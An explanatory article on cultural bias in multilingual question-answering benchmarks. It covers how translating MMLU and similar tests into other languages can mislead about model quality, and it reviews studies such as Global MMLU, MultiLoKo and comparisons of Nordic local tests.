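# Cultural bias in question-answering benchmarks and how cross-cultural curation tries to counter it

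## What is cultural bias in a question-answering benchmark?

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Each question with its reference answer is called an item. A benchmark is culturally biased when its items favor the knowledge or interests of one group, but developers apply its scores to other groups too. Typically, Americans or Europeans write the questions in English and someone else later translates them. A model's score in Hindi or Swedish then depends partly on what the English-speaking authors knew and thought worth asking.

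To run a benchmark, a developer gives the model every question and compares each reply with the reference answer, the one the benchmark's makers count as correct. Some benchmarks offer four options and accept a letter. Others allow a free reply, and a program or a second language model decides whether it matches the reference answer. The accuracy score is the share of questions the model answers correctly.

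People take a benchmark score to mean two things: a model's accuracy on the particular questions in the benchmark, and its accuracy on the wider population of questions like them. *New Report* (2026), an announcement on AI evaluation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates the two. Cultural bias is mostly a problem for the second meaning. If a model answers 80 percent of 800 translated American school questions correctly in Portuguese, that figure is right for those 800 questions but may be a poor estimate of how the model would do on the questions that Brazilians have.

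### Why developers translate English tests

The most common source is MMLU, an English multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects that partly relies on Western knowledge. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers routinely machine-translate MMLU into dozens of languages and treat the result as if it were a native test.

One reason is money. In *Script Fragmentation and Format*, Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025) translated 20 English benchmarks into Bengali with a commercial language model for about $200, though nobody checked the items one by one. Collecting questions from native speakers costs far more per item. For *CaLMQA*, Arora, Karpinska and colleagues (2024) spent $1,427, or roughly $1.55 per question, on 923 questions with answers that paid workers gathered mostly from web forums in eleven languages. The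 team also hired native speakers of twelve less documented languages, such as Fijian and Wolof, to write questions, but could afford reference answers in only one of them.

The other reason to translate a benchmark is to compare scores across languages. Every language gets the same questions, so a difference between a model's English and Bengali scores cannot come from one set of questions being harder. According to *Apples to Apples?* (2026), equal scores on two separate local tests do not show equal performance, because nobody has matched the questions for difficulty.

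Bhowmik and colleagues used this pairing to compare ten models on eight of their benchmarks in both languages, and found that scores were higher in English. But part of the apparent gap came from the scoring rule, which accepted a reply only if it began with the expected answer. Some models gave correct answers that were phrased differently, and did so more often in one language than in the other. For five of the ten models, this shifted the estimated gap by between 0.09 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for one of those five it reversed the gap's direction. This effect would have been very hard to see with two unrelated sets of questions.

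So there are good reasons to translate questions, and translation works well for some content. A sum, for example, has the same answer in Dhaka and Chicago. Translation causes problems when a question's content is specific to a place.

### One question carried from the United States to Brazil

Suppose an American writes the question "At what age can a person legally buy alcohol?" with the reference answer 21, and a developer translates it into Portuguese for use in Brazil, where the age is 18. Real tests contain similar questions. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), for example, includes "What is the legal drinking age?", with 21 as the American answer.

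Three separate things can go wrong with the Portuguese item.

Some questions have different correct answers in different countries, and translating the question accurately doesn't update the reference answer. Suppose a US question about the legal age for buying alcohol is translated into Portuguese as "Com que idade uma pessoa pode comprar bebida alcoólica legalmente?" The reference answer is still 21, so a model that answers 18, the legal age in Brazil, is marked wrong.

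A few such items can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has 100 questions, ten of them like this one, and two models each answer 72 of the other 90 correctly. If the first model gives Brazilian answers to the ten and the second gives American answers, the first scores 72 percent and the second 82 percent. A Brazilian company choosing by score would then pick the second model, even though it gets Brazilian law wrong.

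Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, call such questions "region-conditional" and give voting ages, speed limits and professional licensing rules as examples. They list Portuguese among the languages that do not settle the answer on their own, because people speak it in several countries. Changing 21 to 18 therefore makes the item right for Brazil, but not for everyone who reads Portuguese. The same problem can arise in French, which is the official language of 29 countries by the count of Mor-Lan and colleagues.

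The same question can refer to different things in different places. *XLQA* (Roh, Ju and Lee, 2025) gives the example of asking how long it took to build the Twin Towers. An American means the World Trade Center, which took 11 years, but a Korean reader may think of the LG Twin Towers in Seoul, which took four. Roh and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption behind many multilingual tests that a question has the same meaning and correct answer in every language.

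**The content does not matter to the new reader.** The developer can fix the wrong answer by naming the country in the question: "At what age can a person legally buy alcohol in the United States?" The answer, 21, is then correct in any language. But it is of little use to someone who runs a bar in São Paulo, and a benchmark full of such questions would be a poor test of whether a model can help that person.

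One of the tests used for Icelandic consists of translated science questions from American schools, including one about the causes of low rainfall in Nevada. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) doubt that this question has much bearing on Iceland, and say it would be questionable to give the test's questions to Icelandic pupils without adapting some of the content. The item may still measure some scientific understanding, since the physics of rainfall is the same everywhere, but this is a weaker reason to treat it as a sample of what Icelanders ask. The AI developer OpenAI also complains, in *Introducing IndQA*, that current multilingual tests fail to capture "the things that matter to people where they live".

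Translation can make a question unclear. In a question about the law on buying alcohol, a hasty translator might render "buy alcohol" as "comprar álcool". In Brazil, "álcool" is also the everyday word for the cleaning fluid and for the ethanol used as car fuel, so a model that knows the law may still fail the question.

Some Icelandic benchmarks contain worse translation errors. In one reading test, the correct answer should have been Turkey, the country, but the Icelandic text used the word for the bird, so even a model that understood the passage had no correct option to choose. The test's makers said human experts translated it without machine help, but Ingimundarson and colleagues doubt this. They also randomly sampled 250 items from an Icelandic machine translation of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and none of their three annotators judged any item valid.

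The way a team organizes translation can also introduce errors. Global-MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages, had its questions and answers translated separately, and *Recovered in Translation* (2026) reports grammatical mismatches between them in languages such as Ukrainian. Sources can even disagree about how a benchmark was translated. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) says professional human translators produced the 14-language version of MMLU, while Romanou and colleagues list it as machine-translated.

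Better translation fixes only damaged wording. A perfect Portuguese translation of the original alcohol item would still have the reference answer 21, which is wrong for Brazil. A perfect translation of the version that names the United States would still be a question the bar owner has no reason to ask. Removing these problems requires changing the answer or the subject, but then the Brazilian and American items are no longer the same question, which weakens the comparison between languages that justified translating in the first place.

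Adapting the content by machine is also unsafe. In the Icelandic version of the American science questions, the translation system replaced most personal names with local ones, apparently because it was instructed to. It changed Louis Pasteur to "Louis Guðmundsson" in a question about the process Pasteur invented for milk, so the question no longer named the right person.

### Testing someone and wanting to know

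Whether the version that names the United States is biased depends on why someone would ask it. A person may ask a question to test what someone else knows, as a teacher does when asking a pupil for the boiling point of water, or to learn the answer, as a traveler does when asking when the last train leaves.

Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber (2021) argue in *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering* that research on question answering descends from both kinds of asking and often confuses them. They call the information-seeking kind the Cranfield paradigm, after the English university where the librarian Cyril Cleverdon compared library card indexes. Cleverdon's idea was to test each new system with a reusable collection of searches instead of with users. Such a collection is good to the extent that its searches resemble the ones users would make. Google followed the same logic when it built its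 Natural Questions benchmark from questions people had asked online.

Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber use the term "Manchester paradigm" for question answering meant to probe an answerer or find out which of two is better. Alan Turing proposed his test of machine intelligence at the University of Manchester, and the city was also home to the television quiz *University Challenge*, whose host has the answers on a card. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber say that the user in this paradigm knows more than the system and acts as teacher or examiner, whereas the user in the Cranfield paradigm knows less than the system.

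A test item is biased if it is harder for some answerers for reasons unrelated to the ability the examiner wants to measure. The original alcohol item is clearly biased because it penalizes correct knowledge of Brazil. The version that names the United States is a fair test of whether a model knows American law and can express it in Portuguese. It becomes unfair if the developer reports the result as "general knowledge in Portuguese", because American facts are then used to represent everyone's.

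In a benchmark for information seeking, bias lies in the choice of questions. A well-worded question with a correct answer can still distort the result if few users want to know the answer and the benchmark has many questions like it. Local questions can have this problem too. Because nearly every adult in Brazil knows the legal age for buying alcohol there, it is a reasonable fact to test a model on, but adult Brazilians probably rarely ask about it.

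Much of the confusion arises because developers quote scores on questions designed to test knowledge as evidence that a model will serve people who speak the language. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber place questions from education in the Manchester camp, and most of the widely translated tests draw on exams or resemble them. Even Romanou and colleagues, who collect their questions from local sources, justify their benchmark by the need to serve users in each region but build it mainly from school exams, professional certifications and licensing tests. Some of those questions surely cover things people need to know, such as the speed limit if they are learning to drive, but nobody chose them for that reason.

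One therefore cannot call an item biased without saying what the score is for. More generally, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes validity as a property of how people interpret a test's scores, not of the test alone.

### Whose interests a question can serve

If the purpose is information seeking, one also has to say who is seeking. For a translated question there are three candidates.

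The author's community is the people who share the place and culture the question comes from. For the alcohol item, these are Americans, and an American teenager might well ask it. Arora and colleagues use this group to define a culturally specific question as one that people from the associated culture are more likely than others to ask, or that only they would ask.

The target language is the language a question is translated into. Its speakers' interest here means their interest in their own surroundings. For example, a bar owner in São Paulo wants to know Brazil's age limit, licensing rules and fines.

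A foreign audience consists of people from outside the culture that a question is about who are curious about that culture. It includes a Brazilian student about to spend a year in Ohio and a Brazilian who has watched American films and wonders why the college students in them need fake IDs. The bar owner may also belong to it on the evening before a holiday in Florida. These people also speak the target language, but their interest is in the author's community rather than their own.

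Most efforts to repair translated benchmarks have focused on speakers of the target language and their knowledge of their own culture. Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* that existing tests underrepresent two needs. The first is detailed insider knowledge, such as the purpose of a certain small white room at Peking University. The second is the need of people from other cultures to find information about an unfamiliar one. Their evaluation set, CARE-pro, has a part for each, and for the second part they asked people from other cultures which translated questions made them curious.

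For this audience, the alcohol item still has to name the United States and be written in sound Portuguese. If it does both, 21 is the answer the student wants. The student is asking because the content is foreign, which is also why the item was useless to the bar owner. It is hard to tell from the topic alone whether the same is true of rainfall in Nevada, and the simplest way to find out is to ask some Icelanders.

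## How much of a standard English test depends on Western knowledge?

One item like the alcohol question hardly matters in a test of several thousand. Whether translation distorts a whole benchmark depends on how many of its items require knowledge of a particular place or culture. Researchers have counted such items in MMLU, the usual source of translated tests.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues presented MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). The test covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to US foreign policy, with at least 100 questions in each and about 14,000 in all. Every question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25 percent right. Online workers without special training scored 34.5 percent, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8 percent.

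The count comes from *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou et al., 2024, preprint; Singh et al., 2025, conference proceedings). Singh and colleagues drew 50 questions at random from each subject, 2,850 in total, and asked 200 professional and volunteer annotators to read them in English. Each question had at least three judges, and some had ten.

The annotators had to say whether a correct answer required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. Examples are the meaning of the colored powder at the Hindu festival of Holi (cultural), natural landmarks such as the Grand Canyon (geographic), and the British use of "boot" for the trunk of a car (dialect). Annotators who chose culture or geography also picked the culture or region from a menu.

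A question received a tag if at least half of its annotators chose that tag. Singh and colleagues call this a majority vote, although a tie was enough. Questions with any of the three tags count as culturally sensitive, and the rest count as culturally agnostic.

By this rule 792 of the 2,850 questions, or 28 percent, are culturally sensitive. Of these, 54.7 percent need only geographic knowledge and 32.7 percent only cultural knowledge. Most of the rest need both, and dialect alone accounts for just 0.5 percent. The share varies enormously by subject:

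| Subject group | Questions sampled | Culturally sensitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68% |
| General knowledge | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 35% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| Medicine | 350 | 19 | 5% |
| Science, technology and mathematics (STEM) | 950 | 23 | 2% |
| All | 2,850 | 792 | 28% |

The study's text gives 30 sensitive STEM questions, about 3 percent, but its table gives 23, and only 23 fits the total of 792.

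The 28 percent figure weights every subject equally, because 50 questions were sampled from each. MMLU's subjects differ widely in size (the smallest has 100 questions and the mean is about 246), so the share in the full test may be somewhat higher or lower.

### Sensitive does not mean Western

The 28 percent figure covers MMLU questions about any culture or region, including India, Iraq and Bolivia. In the introductions to both versions of their study, Singh and colleagues mistakenly describe it as the share of MMLU that requires Western knowledge.

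Among the culture tags, 86.5 percent are Western and 4 percent are South Asian, and every other culture has a smaller share. Among the region tags, 64.5 percent are for North America and 20.4 percent for Europe. These percentages leave out questions with several culture or region tags, so they aren't enough to calculate the exact number of Western questions. If about 85 percent of all the sensitive questions concern the West, Western questions make up roughly 24 percent of the sample.

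Even after this modest correction, the test leans heavily toward Western knowledge, and especially toward American knowledge. Of the questions on Western culture, 73.9 percent require knowledge of the United States and 8 percent require knowledge of the United Kingdom. The scheme also classes Sweden as Western, but US accounting rules are not local knowledge there.

### What the label covers

The share of questions that count as sensitive depends partly on the instructions to annotators. The annotation guide classified logical fallacies and philosophical concepts, such as David Hume's account of practical reason, as cultural knowledge, which helps explain why more than 80 percent of the philosophy questions are sensitive. It classified laws and units such as miles as geographic knowledge, but it did not count principles from the social sciences.

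The correct answer to a question about Hume is the same in Delhi and Edinburgh, but the legal drinking age depends on where the question is asked. The label covers both kinds of question, so a developer cannot use it to count the reference answers that would be wrong in another country.

In Moral Scenarios, test-takers read about short everyday actions and decide which are clearly wrong. All 50 of the sampled questions from this subject count as sensitive because their instructions specify "moral standards in the US". Strictly speaking, every answer then depends on what Americans think, even for an action that people almost anywhere would condemn, such as robbing a neighbor. The annotators disagreed about this subject more than about any other. If all 50 questions counted as agnostic, the sensitive share of the sample would drop from 28 to 26 percent.

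Other labelers might also classify the questions differently. Thellmann and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.2 apply the same categories to 217 of the Global MMLU questions. It agreed with the human labels on 73.3 percent of them and missed more than a third of the sensitive ones. On questions that local people had written in five Nordic and Baltic languages, the model agreed with human annotators 90.6 percent of the time. Thellmann and colleagues attribute the difference to English-origin questions, whose cultural cues are often only implicit. By contrast, in *MuBench* (2025), a benchmark in 61 languages, the earlier model GPT-4o flagged far more items as culturally sensitive than human experts did, although it was instructed to flag only clear cases.

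The labels may also be wrong in other languages, because the annotators read only the English text and Singh and colleagues then copied each label to the same question in 41 other languages. One of their examples of dialect knowledge is an economics question about the opportunity costs of a "Mom & Pop"-owned business. A good Portuguese translator would write "small family business", and the question would then need no knowledge of American English. This problem is small because there are few dialect questions. Translation can also damage a universal question. The Icelandic translation system renamed Louis Pasteur in a question that any annotator reading the English would have labelled universal.

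The copied labels also don't depend on who is reading. They mark a question as belonging to some culture, which may well be the reader's own. India accounts for 59 percent of the tags for Asian cultures, and many readers of the Hindi version of the test would know the India-tagged questions from home, but those questions still count as culturally sensitive.

### Why models did better on the sensitive questions

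Singh and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. On the full sample, the models did better on questions that need cultural knowledge ("sensitive" questions) than on those that don't ("agnostic" questions), though one might expect the opposite, especially in translation. The large models with public weights averaged 66.8 percent on the sensitive questions and 61.6 percent on the agnostic ones, while the small models averaged 54.8 and 51.3 percent.

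Models scored higher on the culturally sensitive questions because of the mix of subjects. Humanities make up 56 percent of the sensitive questions and 10 percent of the agnostic ones, while STEM makes up 3 percent of the sensitive questions and 45 percent of the agnostic ones. Models of that generation were generally better at humanities than at STEM. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, averaged 66.4 percent, scoring below that in most STEM subjects and above it in most humanities subjects.

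This effect can hide a model's lower accuracy on culturally sensitive questions. Suppose a model scores three points lower on sensitive questions than on agnostic ones in both fields, with 72 percent against 75 in the humanities and 52 percent against 55 in STEM. With the numbers of humanities and STEM questions in the table above, its overall score would still be higher on the sensitive questions, at 71 percent, than on the agnostic ones, at 59 percent.

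Global MMLU Lite, a smaller version in 15 languages, reduces the problem. It has 200 sensitive and 200 agnostic questions per language, all translated or corrected by people. Singh and colleagues left out the 14 subjects in which every sampled question had the same label, including Moral Scenarios. They took up to five questions of each kind from most of the others. The models scored lower on its sensitive questions than on its agnostic ones, and their scores on the sensitive questions varied more across languages.

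Other researchers have also found lower scores on culturally sensitive questions than on culturally agnostic ones. *The Art of Asking* (2025) reports results for five versions of a model on 200 Global MMLU questions of each kind, in English, German and Spanish. The gap ranged from 3.0 to 7.2 percentage points across the five versions.

The balanced figures therefore better show whether cultural content makes a question harder, though five questions per subject is a small sample for matching. The pattern in the full sample depends on STEM questions being hard for 2024 models, so it may not hold for newer ones. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), ten frontier models answered 500 Global MMLU questions, half of them culturally sensitive. Their average accuracy ranged from 84.5 percent in Turkish to 89.2 percent in English, which is close to the 2020 estimate for human experts.

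### Do the sensitive questions change the ranking?

For a company choosing between models, how the models rank matters more than their scores. In each language, Singh and colleagues ranked the 14 models on all 2,850 questions, then on each subset alone, and counted how many models changed position.

On the sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 of the 14 models changed rank in each language, moving a total of 7.3 places. On the agnostic questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, moving a total of 3.7 places. (The study's tables by language give slightly higher averages for the sensitive questions, about 6.0 models and 8.0 places.) Most of these moves were by one place. The largest was in Malagasy, where Qwen 2.5 32B fell five places. Singh and colleagues conclude that cultural sensitivity significantly affects rankings.

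The comparison is lopsided, however. Agnostic questions make up 72 percent of the full sample, so the agnostic ranking is bound to resemble the full ranking. A model's overall score is 0.72 times its agnostic score plus 0.28 times its sensitive score. If its agnostic score is one point above its overall score, its sensitive score has to be 2.6 points below, because there are 2.6 agnostic questions for every sensitive one. This would be true even if the labels were assigned at random.

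Suppose model A scores 70 percent overall and model B scores 69 percent on both subsets. Model A scores 70.5 on the agnostic questions, half a point above its overall score, and therefore 68.7 on the sensitive ones. That small difference is enough to put model B ahead on the sensitive questions, although model A still leads on the agnostic ones.

Scores on the sensitive subset are also noisier because it has fewer questions. The standard error of a score measures how much it would typically vary across sets of similar questions. For a model that is right 70 percent of the time, it is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / *n*, where *n* is the number of questions. That gives 1.6 percentage points for 792 questions and 1.0 for 2,058. Some of this noise cancels when two models answer the same questions, but models of similar ability can still easily switch ranks.

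The 33,264 culturally sensitive entries in Global MMLU are the same 792 questions in 42 languages. If those questions happen to suit one model, they are likely to suit it in many languages at once, so averaging over the languages does not remove the noise from using so few questions.

Because of the mix of subjects, a model that is strong in mathematics and weaker in history will tend to lose ground on the sensitive questions, whatever it knows about other cultures. Qwen 2.5 32B may be an example. It lost ground in 17 of the 19 languages that Singh and colleagues class as high-resource, meaning those with the most data available. One of the 17 was English, where translation cannot be the cause.

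The English results also give some support to Singh and colleagues. Four models changed rank on each subset in English, even though the overlap, sample sizes and subject mix are the same as in every other language. In Japanese, nine models changed rank on the sensitive questions and none on the agnostic ones. The extra rank changes may come from asking about American culture in other languages. But the counts for single languages vary widely. In Romanian, six models changed rank on the agnostic questions and only two on the sensitive ones.

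The Lite version allows a fairer comparison because its two halves are equal in size and closer in subject. Singh and colleagues report a similar trend there, but it holds only for the spread of scores between languages, not for rankings. The entries in their table, which covers seven models in 15 languages, add up to 33 rank changes on the sensitive half and 43 on the agnostic half. With 200 questions in each half, the standard error at 70 percent accuracy is 3.2 points, so this reversal may well be due to chance. Still, it gives no sign that sensitive questions change the rankings more.

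One could draw many random subsets of 792 questions from the full sample and count the rank changes on each. If 5.7 were well above the usual count, the sensitive questions would have some effect beyond that of sample size. Showing that the effect was cultural would still require comparing sensitive and agnostic questions within the same subjects.

Until someone does this, the rank changes are weak evidence that cultural content changes how models rank. In a 2026 test of 29 models, Thellmann and colleagues found nearly the same rankings on the two subsets.

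## When does a translated test mislead about model quality?

Developers still use translated versions of MMLU to describe how well their models handle other languages. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) covers multilingual performance with two tests, Global MMLU and MILU (a set of exam questions in Indian languages). Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) has one row for multilingual question answering, which gives scores on MMMLU, the 14-language version of MMLU. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.6 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 89.6. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs the smaller version of Global MMLU itself, and the three highest scores in its *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark* are between 92.2 and 93.2 percent.

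Developers could choose untranslated tests instead. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that present benchmarks in languages other than English. They found that 61.4 percent of the benchmarks used material in its original language.

Whether a translated score misleads depends on what someone does with it. A company may want to pick the better of two models. It may also want to know how well the model it picked will work in Hindi. A developer may want to find out which languages need more work. A translated test can be good enough for picking a model and still fail at the other two tasks, as these invented scores show:

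| | Hindi, translated questions | Hindi, local questions | Swedish, translated questions | Swedish, local questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| Model B | 55% | 35% | 45% | 50% |

Model A scores higher in every column, so the company picks the right model from the translated scores alone. But those scores overstate what both models know about India by 20 points. They also suggest that Swedish needs more work than Hindi, when Hindi needs more, judging by the local questions.

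### Local and translated questions in 31 languages

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), a benchmark built at Meta, allows this comparison with real models. It contains 500 questions of local interest in each of 31 languages, including English.

For each language, Hupkes and Bogoychev took the 6,000 Wikipedia pages visited most between 2016 and 2021 and cut passages of up to 3,000 characters from them. Annotators then rated how local each topic was, from 1 (specific to the language, such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden) to 5 (known worldwide, such as YouTube). Hupkes and Bogoychev dropped every topic rated above 3.

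Native speakers wrote challenging questions about the remaining passages, each with one short correct answer. Reviewers from a separate company checked the questions, and two more people tried to answer each one. If either of them thought the reference answer was wrong, or gave a different answer because the question was ambiguous, the question was discarded. Translators then translated the English questions into the other 30 languages, and the questions written in those languages into English. Google Translate also translated the questions in both directions, so that human and machine translation could be compared.

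A Swedish test-taker can therefore get 500 questions about Swedish topics or 500 translated from English. The English questions passed the same locality filter, so they tend to concern things that English speakers know and others may not. Most MMLU questions don't need such local knowledge, so the gap between local and translated questions may well be smaller for MMLU than it is here.

Hupkes and Bogoychev tested 11 models on half of the questions. A program counted a reply as correct only if it matched a reference answer word for word, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The scores were low, with Gemini 2.0 Flash averaging 34.4 percent across the 31 languages, Llama 3.1 405B 34.3 and GPT-4o 34.0. Some scores are poor measures of knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, got 4.8 percent on the English questions because it did not reply in a form the program could read.

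Hupkes and Bogoychev call the difference between a model's scores on local and translated questions in the same language the "locality effect". Their text defines it as the translated score minus the local one, but their summary table does the reverse. Here it means the local score minus the translated score, so a negative value means that translated questions overstate how well the model does on local ones. The published averages fit this definition. Subtracting each model's average effect from its average local score to get its translated score leaves the 11 models in the same order, as Hupkes and Bogoychev report. Adding the effect instead would put Llama 3.1 405B ahead of Gemini and move Claude 3.5 Sonnet from sixth place to fourth.

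Across languages, the locality effect ranged from −22 to +14 points for GPT-4o, −21 to +15 for Gemini, and −13 to +17 for Llama 3.1 405B. These models averaged about 34 percent, so an error of 22 points is more than half of a typical score. An estimate of how much GPT-4o knows about what matters to speakers of a particular language could therefore be much too high or much too low if it were based on the translated questions.

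The models kept their order because these errors cancel. Averaged over the languages, the effect was between −3.3 and +0.8 points for every model, which is small compared with the gap between the best model (34.4 percent) and the worst (2.5 percent). The order is less certain at the top, where less than half a point separates the first three models, and it could easily have been different on either set. The finding also concerns averages over many languages, so a company that sells only in Sweden would still need to know which model is best in Swedish.

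### Which languages need work?

Hupkes and Bogoychev also ranked the languages from easiest to hardest, first by the models' average scores on local questions and then by their average scores on translated ones. The rank correlation was fairly high at 0.78, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But a developer usually works on one model, and the correlation for individual models ranged from 0.45 to 0.88. For the three best models, it was between 0.54 and 0.65. A developer who chose languages by translated scores would often have chosen different ones by local scores.

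The local scores can mislead too. Tagalog had the second-highest average, ahead of most European languages, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers wrote easier questions. Part of a large locality effect may therefore come from the difficulty of the local questions rather than from what the models know.

Asking the local questions in English helps separate the difficulty of the questions from the models' command of the language. Bengali ranked 26th of the 31 languages when the models answered questions about Bengali topics in Bengali, but fourth when they answered the same questions in English. Hindi rose from 14th to fifth. The Bengali questions were therefore not especially hard, and the problem was probably the models' command of Bengali. For most languages, though, the models did better when asked in the local language, perhaps because their training texts discussed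 the topic mainly in that language. Even the best models gave correct answers in both languages to fewer than half of the questions they got right in at least one.

Translation quality also matters. Replacing human translations of the questions with Google's lowered every model's average score by 2 to 34 percent of its value. The models' ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.97, with three swaps between neighbors), but the estimated difficulty of some languages changed by up to 12 points. A low score on a machine-translated test can therefore reflect bad translation, which more training in that language would not fix.

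### Choosing a model for one language

Anyone choosing a model for Swedish needs to know whether translated tests rank models in the same order as locally written ones. Thellmann and colleagues checked this in *Gold vs. Translation* for Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They ran 29 models, from under 1.7 billion to over 70 billion parameters, on MMLU questions translated with DeepL and on tests written by local people. This gave them seven pairings of a local test with translated MMLU in the same language.

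Two of the local tests came from INCLUDE, the forerunner of the exam-based benchmark that Romanou and colleagues published in 2026. They contain 224 Estonian and 534 Lithuanian multiple-choice questions.

Thellmann and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly two tests rank models. Leaving ties aside, the tests put (1 + tau) / 2 of all model pairs in the same order, so two random rankings would agree on about half. Translated MMLU had a tau of 0.89 with Skolprov, a collection of Swedish exams, which means they agreed on about 94 percent of pairs. Its tau with SwedishFacts, a test about Swedish people and events, was 0.51, which means agreement on about 75 percent.

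High agreement can arise without the translated test measuring anything specific to the local one. A large model usually beats a small one on almost any test, so two tests with little in common may still rank 29 models of very different sizes alike. Thellmann and colleagues therefore asked whether the translated score helps to predict the local score once one already knows how big a model is and how well it reads the language. They measured reading with Belebele, a comprehension test that exists in many languages, and fitted two regressions for each pairing:

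local score = a + b₁ × log(model size) + b₂ × reading score

local score = a + b₁ × log(model size) + b₂ × reading score + b₃ × translated score

The first regression predicts local scores from a model's size and reading ability. The second adds the translated score as a predictor, so the two regressions are nested. R² is the share of the variation in local scores that each regression explains. If adding the translated score raises R² by more than chance would, the translated score provides information about local scores that size and reading ability do not.

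With only 29 models, a few can easily create or hide an effect. Thellmann and colleagues therefore called a result robust only if the improvement was statistically significant, if b₃ stayed above zero when they redrew the set of models at random 5,000 times, and if the effect remained when they removed any one of 17 model families. They called a result marginal if it was significant but failed either of the other checks.

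| Local test | Content | Kendall's tau | Top-five models in common | Rise in R² | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | University entrance and health licensing exams | 0.89 | 5 | 0.128 | robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | School exams | 0.88 | 5 | 0.024 | robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | Exams | 0.87 | 5 | 0.076 | robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | Public broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4 | 0.041 | robust |
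| DanishCitizenTest | Citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 | 3 | 0.009 | marginal |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | Exams | 0.72 | 3 | 0.059 | marginal |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish people and events | 0.51 | 3 | 0.035 | null |

The rise in R² is hard to compare across rows because it depends on how much the first regression left unexplained. On the Estonian school exams, size and reading ability already explained 95.4 percent of the variation. The translated score added only 2.4 points, about half of what remained.

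In the opposite case, SwedishFacts, the rise of 0.035 was larger than the one for the Estonian exams but was not significant (p = 0.242). That p-value implies that all three predictors together explain only about 40 percent of the variation on SwedishFacts, so something else separates the models there.

Thellmann and colleagues think a translated test is a good stand-in for a local test that covers similar material, as entrance exams do, and a poor one for a local test about the place itself. The two ends of the table fit this explanation well, but the middle fits it less well. NRK-Quiz covers Norwegian culture, geography and current affairs, and the evidence for it is robust. The two Estonian tests both consist of exam questions, but one has a tau of 0.88 and the other 0.72. The second has only 224 questions, which gives a score of 70 percent a standard error of about 3 points, so chance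 may explain much of that difference.

The study also can't show whether the low agreement on SwedishFacts comes from the test's format, its Swedish content, or both. SwedishFacts is the only local test without answer options, and writing "Selma Lagerlöf" is a different task from picking option C. The MultiLoKo results are a hint that format plays some part, because both its local and its translated questions call for short written answers and the order of the models did not change. But that result was an average over many languages, which would hide disagreements in a single one. Running a multiple-choice version of SwedishFacts on the same 29 models would help to settle the matter.

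Thellmann and colleagues found that the culturally sensitive and agnostic questions in translated MMLU rank models nearly identically, with a tau between 0.91 and 0.94 depending on the language. A developer therefore can't replace a Swedish test by picking out the sensitive questions from a Swedish translation of MMLU. Most of those questions are about the United States, and questions about American history apparently rank models much as chemistry questions do.

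For choosing between the best models, the top of the ranking is more useful than tau. On the Danish citizenship test, tau was fairly high at 0.82, but two of the five best models on translated MMLU were not among the five best on the Danish questions. The 29 models also differed far more in size than the models on a typical company's shortlist. The leading models in Google DeepMind's table differ by one to three points, and Thellmann and colleagues' results do not show that such small differences would reappear on a local test.

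### Comparing tests with what users prefer

Local exams still measure only exam performance, so another approach is to compare test scores with the judgments of people who use the models. These judgments usually come from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to calculate a rating for each model, called an Elo rating after the system used in chess.

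Wu and colleagues compared these human preference ratings, as of December 2024, with the rankings of 30 models on eight widely used translated or multilingual benchmarks. They then added CMMLU, a collection of questions from Chinese exams. Its rank correlation with human preference in Chinese was 0.68, compared with 0.47 for a machine translation of MMLU and 0.49 for Global MMLU. Wu and colleagues conclude that tests made for a particular place are crucial and that good translation also helps.

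Their data support this only partly. The difference between 0.47 and 0.49 is too small to support any conclusion about translators. The larger difference, between 0.47 and 0.68, is also uncertain with only 30 models. By the standard approximation, the 95 percent interval is about 0.13 to 0.71 for the lower correlation and about 0.43 to 0.84 for the higher one. The comparison is somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest because the same models took both tests, but it covers only one language and one local test.

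However, two translated tests correlated more strongly with preferences in Chinese than the Chinese test, CMMLU, did. The correlation was 0.82 for ARC, a set of American school science questions, and 0.86 for MGSM, a set of arithmetic problems. Wu and colleagues explain that reasoning depends little on language. That is plausible, but it also means that a test can track preferences closely without any local content, so CMMLU's advantage over MMLU may not come from its being Chinese.

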